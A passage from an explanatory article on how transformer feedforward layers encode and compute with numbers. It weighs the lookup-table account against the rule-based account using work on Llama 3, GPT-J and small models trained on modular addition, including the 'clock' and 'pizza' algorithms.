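# How feedforward layers represent order and number in language models

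## Numbers, feedforward layers and the two accounts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each have an attention layer and a feedforward layer. These models learn from ordinary text to add two-digit numbers, tell which of two years is earlier and work out which month comes six months after August, although nobody programs in a procedure for these tasks. Interpretability researchers try to recover the learned procedures from the trained weights, and when they study numbers, they keep finding that the feedforward layers are involved.

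Researchers disagree about what feedforward layers do with numbers. In one account, the layers look up stored responses to patterns seen in training, and in the other, they apply a general rule to an encoded quantity. Stating either account precisely requires some technical concepts, which a single sum is enough to introduce.

### One sum on its way through the model

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt "27+48=" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta with publicly downloadable weights, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each integer from 0 to 999 has its own token (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, *Convergent Evolution*, 2026), so the prompt becomes four tokens: 27, +, 48 and =. The range of integers with their own tokens differs between models (the older GPT-J has single tokens only up to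 361), and tokenizers split longer numbers into several tokens.

A token is an index into a table of vectors. The index for "27" doesn't encode that 27 is less than 48 or that it ends in the same digit as 37. If the model represents these facts, training must have put them into the vectors or into the layers that process them.

Each of the four positions now has a running vector, the residual stream, which in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is 4,096 numbers long. It passes through 32 blocks, and each block adds to it:

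hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the vector after block l, aˡ is the attention layer's contribution and mˡ is the feedforward layer's. Attention can draw on the current position and all earlier ones. The feedforward layer works on one position at a time, so at "=" it cannot combine 27 with 48 until attention has copied information about both numbers to that position. After the last block, the model turns the final vector at "=" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "75" should score highest.

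Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this route in Llama 3 8B for prompts of this form. The first feedforward layer adds information about each number at that number's position. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 48. A few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) then move information to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Six heads in all are enough for addition. After that, the feedforward layers do the work at the "=" position. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe much the same division of labour in GPT-J, where heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the numbers and feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the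 sum.

Nikankin and colleagues established the route using a probe, ablation and activation patching. Most findings about numbers in language models depend on at least one of these methods.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from another model's activations. The probe used here had to pick the answer from 1,000 candidates, and it succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not whether any later layer uses it.

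Ablation switches off a neuron, a direction or a whole layer, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measures what the model can no longer do. The choice of replacement value can change the result, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out. A measurement of the damage therefore means little unless the replacement value is reported with it.

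Activation patching replaces some of the activations on one prompt with those from another, such as "21+17=", and checks whether the output moves towards the other prompt's answer. This tests whether the replaced activations play a causal role, but the patch may activate a dormant pathway. *Position* (2026) lists this among the possibilities that researchers tend to rule out without saying so. Patching one site at a time can also miss effects that depend on two sites together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised connections.

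### The layer as a sum over neurons

Write x for the residual-stream vector at one position, after a normalising step. The original form of the feedforward layer, without its constant terms, is

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

K and V are matrices with one row per neuron, and f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Taken row by row, the same formula reads

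FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its reading vector kᵢ, which is large when x points in roughly the same direction as kᵢ. It passes the result through f, multiplies its writing vector vᵢ by the output, and adds the product to the residual stream. Neurons in the same layer do not affect one another's activations, and their combined effect is the sum of their contributions. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 feedforward layers.

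Llama 3 and most other recent models use a gated version:

FF(x) = Σᵢ s(x·gᵢ) (x·uᵢ) dᵢ

Each neuron now has two reading vectors, a gate gᵢ and an "up" vector uᵢ, and one writing vector dᵢ. The Swish function, s(z) = z/(1+e⁻ᶻ), is near zero when z is strongly negative and near z when z is large. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When the gate is open and x·uᵢ is below zero, the neuron subtracts its writing vector, so the same neuron can push towards an answer on one prompt and away from it on another.

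The multiplication matters more for arithmetic. A plain neuron can only add up what it reads about the two numbers and apply the nonlinear function f to the total. A gated neuron can read one number through its gate and the other through its up vector, then multiply the results. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found neurons that do this in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. On questions such as "It is 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?", one neuron's gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Of the 28 neurons in that layer that mattered most for addition, about 17 split the inputs this way on questions about hours, weekdays and months. None did so on bare sums, where both readings mixed both numbers.

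### Keys, values and what they held

In 2020 most research on transformers concerned attention, although feedforward layers held about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron is a stored key-value pair. The key is the reading vector kᵢ, a pattern that triggers the neuron, and the value is the writing vector vᵢ, which the neuron then contributes. The lookup account takes its vocabulary from this proposal.

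To see what the keys stored, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and graduate students looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of them. Every key had at least one such pattern, and the average was 3.6. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers responded to topics and meanings. One key in layer 13, for example, responded to passages that break off in the middle of a time range.

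The values showed a less clear pattern. The team converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that followed the key's strongest trigger. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Single pairs did not often decide the output either, so the layers did not work like a table that matches each input to one row. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value.

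The annotators saw only the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's activation rose steadily with the size of a number, those passages would all contain large numbers, and the annotator would write down "large numbers" without noticing the graded response. More basically, the sum over neurons is an algebraic identity that holds for every feedforward layer, including one that an engineer wired by hand to do exact arithmetic. Calling the rows keys and values is therefore not by itself evidence for lookup over computation.

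Researchers still use this interpretation despite this. Nikankin and colleagues extend it to gated layers by treating the product of the two readings as the activation of the key. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared a model's own neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained separately to split activations into simpler parts. They found the two about equally easy to interpret. Researchers still disagree about whether the single neuron is the right unit, since an interpretable feature may be spread over several neurons.

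### Ways to code a number

A model that "represents 37" might encode the number's order relative to others, its magnitude, or its digits, 3 and 7. Order is enough to tell that 37 comes before 48, while magnitude also gives the distance between them. A code that squeezes large numbers together distorts the distances between them but still ranks them correctly. Months, weekdays and clock hours also have a cyclic position, a place in a series that returns to its start. Two items can be close by one of these measures and not by another. For example, 99 and 100 are neighbours in magnitude but have no digit in common, and December and January are neighbours in the calendar but eleven apart by number.

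The simplest code for numbers is linear. A number's position along some direction in the residual stream increases in proportion to its value, so 37 lies between 36 and 38, 37 steps from zero. One dot product then recovers both magnitude and order. The last digit is harder to read from this code because the numbers that end in 7 are spread along the line, with other numbers between them.

A circular code places a number n at the angle 2πn/T on a circle of period T, and the two coordinates of that point, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), make up a Fourier feature. With T = 10, the number 37 goes round 3.7 times and stops at 252°, where the cosine is −0.309 and the sine −0.951. The number 47 makes one more full turn and stops at the same point, as do 27 and 7. The circle keeps the residue, the remainder after division by T, and loses everything else. Last digits become easy to read and size disappears.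 (A digit code need not be circular. A model could give each final digit a direction of its own, with no sense in which 7 lies next to 8.)

Several circles together make up the loss. The table sets 37 beside two numbers that are close to it in different ways.

| Code | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Circle, period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Circle, period 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
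| Circle, period 10 | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| Circle, period 100 | 133.2° | 136.8° | 169.2° |

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this combination of one line and four circles to the residual streams of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call the shape a generalized helix, and it takes nine coordinates to describe.

The short periods are useful even though the last digit already determines whether a number is even and its remainder after division by five. Odd and even numbers alternate around the circle of period 10, so no straight line separates them, but they sit at opposite ends of the circle of period 2. The circle of period 100 distinguishes all numbers below 100 in principle, but 37 and 38 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would confuse them. As Feucht and colleagues explain, following earlier work, the short periods separate nearby numbers that the long periods barely distinguish.

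### Lookup or computation

On the lookup account, the feedforward layers at the "=" position hold separate responses to separate input patterns. For 27 + 48, some pattern in the numbers matches a set of keys whose values make "75" more likely, so a correct answer is little evidence of how the model will do on sums with other patterns. On the computational account, the layers apply one rule to an encoded quantity, so the same weights would also work for a pair of numbers that never appeared together in training.

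Such a rule could use the circles. On the circle of period 10, 27 sits at 252° and 48 at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of residue 5, the last digit of 75. A network holds the cosines and sines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, but it can add them using the identity cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. For 27 and 48, this gives −0.096 − 0.904 = −1, the cosine of 180°. The identity requires multiplying a value read from one number by a value read from the other, and gated neurons can compute such products. If the network does this on every circle, it doesn't need a separate entry for each pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add by a version of this procedure, known as the "Clock" algorithm.

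*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives the strongest version of the lookup account. It argues that feedforward layers cannot multiply exactly because they are piecewise linear, so training settles on a memorized table of patterns and results, and the layer can only interpolate between nearby entries when an input is unfamiliar. Plain ReLU layers are piecewise linear, but the paper tests LLaMA-2-7B, which has gated layers. Two gated neurons with the same writing vector and opposite reading vectors yield an exact product, because s(z)w + s(−z)(−w) = zw. Training might still settle on a table even though gated layers can multiply exactly.

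A less ambitious argument for lookup seems more persuasive. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a single layer of Llama 3 8B has more neurons than that, so the model could easily memorize the answer for every pair. Next-token prediction also doesn't reward a general rule over a table that gives the same answers.

Some arguments for computation are also weak. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, features of a sum such as carries and digits become readable in an orderly sequence through the layers. It takes this as support for a "computation-like" process over rote memory, but a chain of lookups could produce the same sequence. Accurate representations of a model's inputs also do not show that it applies a rule to them. In a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled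 Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that probes recovered the last digits of the two operands with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Several of the most detailed studies fall between the two accounts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorized sums. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced the sum 36+59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one path that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that uses "lookup table" features, one of which links a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to an answer ending in 5. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical observations, where a measurement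 that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

That feature is a single table entry, but it covers 200 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 and an open-ended range of contexts. Long addition as children learn it also uses a memorized table, for single digits, so finding a table somewhere in the model does not settle which account is right. The accounts differ on how many inputs one stored item serves, and whether those include inputs the model did not see in training. If 27+48 has its own entry, damaging that entry should leave 26+49 intact. If the model instead adds using a component that repeats with period 10, damaging that component should corrupt the last digits of sums in general but preserve their approximate sizes.

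## What a feedforward layer can do with numbers, in theory and in small trained models

The feedforward equation, a weighted sum over neurons, can hold either a table or a rule. Suppose the residual stream encodes a number n from 0 to 99 as a position on a line. Let neuron k compute ReLU(n − k), which stays at zero until n passes k and then rises by one with each step. Together with a constant term for f(0), ninety-nine such neurons (k = 0 to 98) can reproduce any list of 100 outputs, whether it holds the doubles of the numbers or a hundred lottery draws. Each neuron bends the output line at its own threshold, and its writing weight sets how sharply:

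weight of neuron k = f(k+1) − 2f(k) + f(k−1)

Neuron 0 has the weight f(1) − f(0). For random outputs, nearly all the weights are nonzero. For f(n) = 2n the slope never changes, so neuron 0 has weight 2 and the other 98 have weight 0. The reading vectors are the same in both cases, and only the written values differ. The rule is a special case in which those values follow such a simple pattern that most neurons contribute nothing. Neuron 0 also gives the right output for 140, which is not on the list.

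With two inputs, the table gets much bigger. If the residual stream at the "=" position has a separate direction for each possible first number and each possible second number, one neuron can detect the pair 27 and 48 by computing ReLU(x₂₇ + y₄₈ − 1), where x₂₇ is 1 if the first number is 27 and 0 otherwise, and y₄₈ is 1 if the second number is 48 and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for this pair and 0 for every other, so the neuron can write the vector for "75" without affecting the output for any other pair. With 10,000 neurons, one for each pair, a layer can reproduce any function of two whole numbers below 100, including addition.

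For any rule, then, a lookup table can give the same outputs on any finite set of inputs, so those outputs alone can't show whether a model uses the rule or the table. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on exactly these 10,000 sums. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% correctly and GPT-J 80.5%, but the scores alone don't indicate whether the models use a rule or a table.

At the other extreme, a single neuron could add. If the numbers a and b lie on the same line, ReLU(a + b) is their sum s, and the model can choose a token by giving each candidate c the score 2cs − c². This equals s² − (c − s)², so it is highest at c = s. The neighbouring candidates score only one point lower, and an error of more than half a step in s produces a wrong answer. Preliminary results from Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added this way, because its linear code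 is too noisy.

### Counting the entries

A much smaller table can make up for the noise. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table for it needs 10 × 10 = 100 entries. For 27 + 48, the entry for 7 and 8 gives 5. If a rough linear estimate places the sum between 71 and 79, it must be 75, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The estimate can now be off by 4 in either direction, eight times the error that the purely linear method tolerates.

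The saving grows with the range. For numbers up to 999, a full table needs a million entries, while the last-digit table still needs only 100, each covering 10,000 pairs. But the rough estimate is harder to make, because it must stay within the same 4 units on sums ten times as large.

Whether a table of digit pairs counts as lookup or computation depends on which sums the training data left out. If the data lacked 27 + 48 but included 37 + 18, the model has an entry for 7 and 8 and can answer a sum it never saw, as the computational account predicts. The model has no such entry if the data lacked every sum of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 8, so it fails, as the lookup account predicts. Long addition by hand and a processor's adder also use a small table. Maltoni and Ferrara (2024), in *Arithmetic with language models*, note that binary addition needs only an eight-row table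 for two bits and a carry, and a way of passing the carry along.

### Adding on a circle

A rule for last digits can do without the 100 entries. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers on a circle, the layer needs both coordinates of the angle α + β. The identity for the cosine, cos α cos β − sin α sin β, has a counterpart for the sine:

sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The two identities together require four products. To compute cos α cos β, one gated neuron can read cos α through its gate and cos β through its up vector. Adding a second neuron that reads −cos α and −cos β in the same way makes the product exact.

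Eight neurons can therefore add on one circle, and 32 can add on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a variant of the gated layer without the nonlinear function. Each neuron in this variant computes one exact product, so 16 neurons would be enough for all four circles. These bilinear layers do almost as well as gated ones at language modelling.

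To choose a token, the model can compare the resulting angle with the angle γ of each candidate. The cosine of the difference is

cos(α+β−γ) = cos(α+β) cos γ + sin(α+β) sin γ

For a given candidate, cos γ and sin γ are constants, so this step is a weighted sum and needs no more products. The table shows the sums of the cosines for 27 + 48.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
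|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 74 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 175 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The neighbour 74 scores far below the right answer, 75, although it would be the hardest candidate to rule out if numbers were represented on a line. The closest rivals below 100 are 65 and 85, each ten away. The candidate 175 ties with 75, so the model needs at least a rough linear code to separate them.

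It is less clear that language models multiply in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by representing them on circles, but could not isolate the products that are supposed to create the circular representation of the sum.

### Comparing with thresholds

Comparing two numbers is easier than adding them. If a and b lie on the same line, a single neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) is active exactly when a is larger, even for pairs not seen in training.

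Completing a phrase such as "the war lasted from 1737 to 17" requires more, because the model has to favour every two-digit ending above 37 and no others. Neurons with staggered thresholds can do this. If n is the last two digits of the starting year, the difference ReLU(n − 36) − ReLU(n − 37) is 0 when n is 36 or less and 1 when n is 37 or more. Suppose this pair of neurons lowers the score of the ending 37, and a similar pair does the same for each of the other endings. Then all the endings up to n lose score and the later ones keep theirs. Ten coarser thresholds, one per decade, would use fewer neurons but couldn't distinguish years within a decade.

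A table for the same task has one entry for each starting year, and that entry raises the scores of all later endings. With a hundred thresholds and a hundred entries, the two designs are similar in size and can give identical outputs, but deleting one part affects them differently. Deleting the table's entry for 37 causes errors only for wars that start in 1737. If the threshold at 37 is deleted instead, the ending 37 keeps its score for all 63 starting years from 37 to 99, so the model may predict that a war that began in 1790 ended in 1737.

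### What training finds

Training might not find any of these constructions. This is hard to check in language models, because their training text is so large that researchers can't easily tell which sums it contained. Researchers therefore train small models on a single arithmetic task and choose exactly which examples the models see. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a modulus, like the hours on a clock.

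Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its feedforward layer to add modulo 113. They trained it on about 3,830 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs, or 30%. The model soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low at first and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

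In the early stage, the network memorized about 3,830 answers using 512 neurons and its other weights, so a layer with fewer neurons than inputs may still hold a table.

To find out what came later, the team used Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The vectors for the input numbers had notable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them. At frequency 14, for example, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round a circle 14 times. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Accuracy did not change when the team replaced all 433 neurons' activations with the formulas' values.

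The ablations are stronger evidence than the periodic activations, which could be a by-product of something else. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the model's outputs significantly raised its loss (a measure of prediction error). Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the team deleted the ten directions in the neuron activations that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the model did worse than uniform guessing.

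The team used similar ablations to follow the change during training. Removing the five frequencies should barely hurt a memorized table, which is spread across all frequencies, but should ruin a circular rule that depends on those five. For the first 1,400 passes, the model fitted its training pairs without them. From then until about pass 9,400, it depended on them more and more, even though its scores on training and test pairs hardly moved. The network therefore contained both a table and a rule for thousands of passes. Its scores on test pairs improved only when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, had begun to remove the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalized.

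### Clocks and pizzas

The angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues described is now called the "clock" algorithm, and it uses attention for at least some of its multiplication. Attention can multiply because it weights a value taken from one token by a strength that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) prevented this by holding the attention strengths constant. The feedforward layer then received only the average of the two numbers' vectors, and its ReLU neurons had to do the remaining computation. The network still learned to add modulo 59.

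It did so with what the team calls the "pizza" algorithm. The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, whose coordinates are

(cos α + cos β)/2 = cos((α−β)/2) cos((α+β)/2)

(sin α + sin β)/2 = cos((α−β)/2) sin((α+β)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies at half the summed angle, or directly opposite if cos((α−β)/2) is negative. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. The layer has to identify the slice regardless of which side of the centre the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLU neurons to compute, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

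The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle did not depend on the difference. Errors that depend on the difference are evidence of a rule, because a table of separate answers would give no reason to expect them.

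Later work casts doubt on how separate the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) compared 703 trained networks and re-examined models that Zhong's team had published. Even in the "clock" model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in what a group of same-frequency neurons received, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that defines the pizza. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Since Moisescu-Pareja's team looked mainly at the inputs to the neurons and Zhong's team at the outputs of the whole network, the difference in errors still needs an explanation.

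### How blunt neurons give exact answers

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a description that covers clocks, pizzas and plain feedforward networks. Before the ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron computes

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

where n is the modulus, f is the neuron's frequency, and s and t are the values of a and b to which it responds most. It then raises each candidate c in proportion to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n).

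A neuron with f = 1, s = 27 and t = 48 responds most strongly to 27 + 48 and slightly less to 26 + 49. It promotes the answer 75 the most, and 74 and 76 nearly as much. On its own, it looks like a stored key (numbers near 27 and 48) and value (answers near 75). At higher frequencies, the preferred values repeat at regular intervals, so a neuron responds to something close to a residue.

Neurons with different frequencies narrow down the answer together. The team compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be uniquely identified by its remainders after division by several numbers. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The neurons do this approximately, using soft groups of nearby values instead of exact remainders. In networks with learned number vectors or more than one hidden layer, the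 number of frequencies grew only logarithmically with the modulus. In the plain feedforward networks, the team could replace every neuron with a fitted formula of this type and keep 100% accuracy.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such imprecise neurons can produce exact answers. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, and each neuron settled on one frequency. Among neurons with the same frequency, the preferred values spread evenly around the circle, so that most of the error in one neuron's contribution cancels against errors in others. For an idealized version of the network, with squared activations and a perfectly even spread, they prove that the score of candidate c is proportional to

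−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where p is the modulus, each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if not. For 27 + 48 modulo 113, this gives a full peak at 75, two false peaks of half the height at 54 and 96, and the same low score for the other 110 candidates.

Together, the waves thus produce nearly the same output as a table with one cell marked and the rest blank. The rule lies in how the neurons are spaced relative to one another, so someone who examined them one at a time would find loose associations between ranges of inputs and ranges of answers, and might conclude that the network works by rough heuristics. This doesn't show that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 combine in the same way, but a list of single-neuron patterns can't rule it out.

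He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activation function after training. With an absolute value, a square or a fourth power, the network still got every sum right. With a cube, or with no nonlinearity at all, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 possible answers. The solution apparently needs only the part of the activation function that gives the same output for an input and its negative. A memorized table fitted to the exact shape of ReLU would probably stop working after such a change.

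Researchers can also miss a rule because they look for it in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess comes from the choice of Fourier transform. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, such as 2 = 3², 4 = 3⁴ and 1 = 3⁶. Multiplying 2 by 4 therefore only requires adding the exponents 2 and 4, which gives 3⁶, or 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent reveals that the networks use a few clean frequencies and multiply by adding on circles. The exponents rise and fall irregularly as the numbers increase, so the network presumably stores an exponent for each number and then applies a rule to the stored exponents.

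### Models trained only on ordinary addition

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, and most models write their answers as several tokens. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model with about 701,000 parameters to add binary numbers below 128, one bit per token. They trained it on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs, and in fewer than 50 passes it became almost perfect on both those pairs and the other 4,096, with no delay between the two. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the delay disappears when the network is trained on enough of the pairs. The model could not have succeeded by interpolating between similar-looking inputs, because changing one input bit can flip all eight bits of the answer.

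As a control, Maltoni and Ferrara trained the model on the same inputs with random answers, which it could only memorize. After 1,000 passes it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers but made no progress on the withheld pairs. Because memorizing was so much harder than learning real addition, they infer that the model had found a computational shortcut for addition. This is good evidence against a table of whole sums, but it does not rule out the eight-row table for bits and carries, which would also generalize to unseen pairs.

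The tokenizer matters a great deal for decimal numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters from random weights on addition alone. Some models added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of up to three digits. Others added only numbers whose sum is at most 999, so each number and each answer was one token. The team repeated every run with two optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights) and two random starting points.

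All the models that added longer numbers developed clear circular codes, and linear probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The single-token models varied from run to run, and probes for the same remainders performed near chance. With one of the optimizers, the model generalized from one starting point but never from the other.

The explanation is that a model adding in three-digit chunks must compute each chunk of the answer as the sum of two chunks and a possible carry, modulo 1000. The factors of 1000 favour periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A single-token sum never wraps around, so, as Fu and colleagues point out, the training examples would look the same if the sums were modulo 1111. The periods changed with the base of the numerals. In models trained in base 15, probes could recover the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which has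 no factors that would split the task into independent smaller ones, the frequencies were arbitrary and the probes performed at chance.

The lack of a period-10 code is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a lookup table, since circles with other periods could also support a rule for single-token sums. Short sums are single-token sums in Llama 3 too, so they alone would not have forced the model to develop period-10 circles. Fu and colleagues find that ordinary text can produce these circles.

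### Tests that could separate the accounts

The constructions and the small models suggest five tests. The table below uses the strictest form of the lookup account, with one stored response for each pair of numbers.

| Test | Prediction of lookup | Prediction of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen inputs | The model fails on pairs absent from training | The model succeeds wherever it encodes both numbers well |
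| Units needed | The number grows with the number of pairs | The number grows slowly as the range widens |
| Damage after ablation | A few unrelated sums fail and the rest survive | Many sums fail in a regular way, for example with wrong last digits but the right size |
| Reuse across tasks | Sums, clock times and months have separate units | The same units serve all of them |
| Locality of edits | An editor can change one answer alone | Changing the shared weights changes other answers too |

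A fair test on unseen pairs must withhold both orders of each pair. The network of He and colleagues treats 27 + 48 and 48 + 27 alike, so while it was still memorizing, it correctly answered reversed versions of its training pairs but failed on pairs it had seen in neither order. To detect a last-digit table, the test must also withhold whole combinations of digits, such as every sum of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 8. Nanda's network succeeds on unseen pairs, but Maltoni and Ferrara caution against calling its solution an algorithm, because it works only for the modulus in its training data.

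A single neuron count is little help in judging whether a model computes its answers or memorizes them, because 512 neurons could help to memorize thousands of answers. Training on wider and wider ranges of numbers and measuring how many more neurons are needed is more informative. McCracken and colleagues took this approach when they counted frequencies. It is feasible for small models but much harder for a language model that someone else has trained.

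The result of an ablation depends on what is removed. If hundreds of overlapping neurons compute the sums together, removing one weakens many sums slightly and may cause no errors, which could look like removing an unimportant entry from a table. Nanda and colleagues got a clear result because they removed whole frequencies. Even then, the remaining circles may compensate, as they do in the pizza networks. An ablation would be most informative if it caused a pattern of errors that a specific rule predicts in advance, such as failures on opposite pairs or, in the idealized network of He and colleagues, wrong answers at 2a and 2b.

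If a model uses the same components for different sums, that is strong evidence that it doesn't store a separate entry for each sum. But it could still be reusing a small shared table, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with its entry for 6 and 9. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons to help add hours, weekdays and months, and this doesn't rule out a shared table either.

Editing a model to change its answer to one sum is informative mainly when other answers change too. If changing existing weights to alter 27 + 48 also spoils 37 + 58, the two sums probably rely on some of the same computation. An edit that changes only 27 + 48 doesn't prove that the original answer was stored separately, because an editor can add an exception to any rule, for example a new neuron that fires only for 27 and 48 and writes "76".

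In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the independent components of a task develop separately when bilinear layers are trained, so an editor can remove one without disturbing the rest. Their derivation assumes small initial weights and a simplified error measure. They also report that removal is more selective than in ReLU networks. These components are parts of a rule, such as one frequency, and removing a frequency would affect a great many sums at once.

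## Evidence from errors, rare numbers and training data

Researchers can check some of these predictions without access to the weights, using a model's answers and some knowledge of its training text. If the lookup account is right, the entry for a sum that rarely occurs in the text should be weak or missing, so the model should fail on rare combinations of numbers, whatever their size. If the computational account is right, errors should depend on the size of the numbers or the structure of the problem. For example, a noisy linear code would make the model confuse nearby numbers, and an unreliable carrying step would cause errors in sums with many carries.

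This contrast is hard to see in ordinary text because large numbers are usually also rare. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a benchmark of school mathematics problems, gives two reasons to expect more errors on large numbers: tokenizers split them into pieces, and they appear less often in training data. Lower accuracy on large numbers is therefore consistent with either explanation.

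### Rare numbers in sums

GPT-J's training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so researchers can count how often each number appears in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, then had the model add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth with its accuracy on the rarest tenth.

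With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the products right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for common numbers than for rare ones. It got 88.2% of the sums right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the numbers counted as rare occur millions of times in the Pile.

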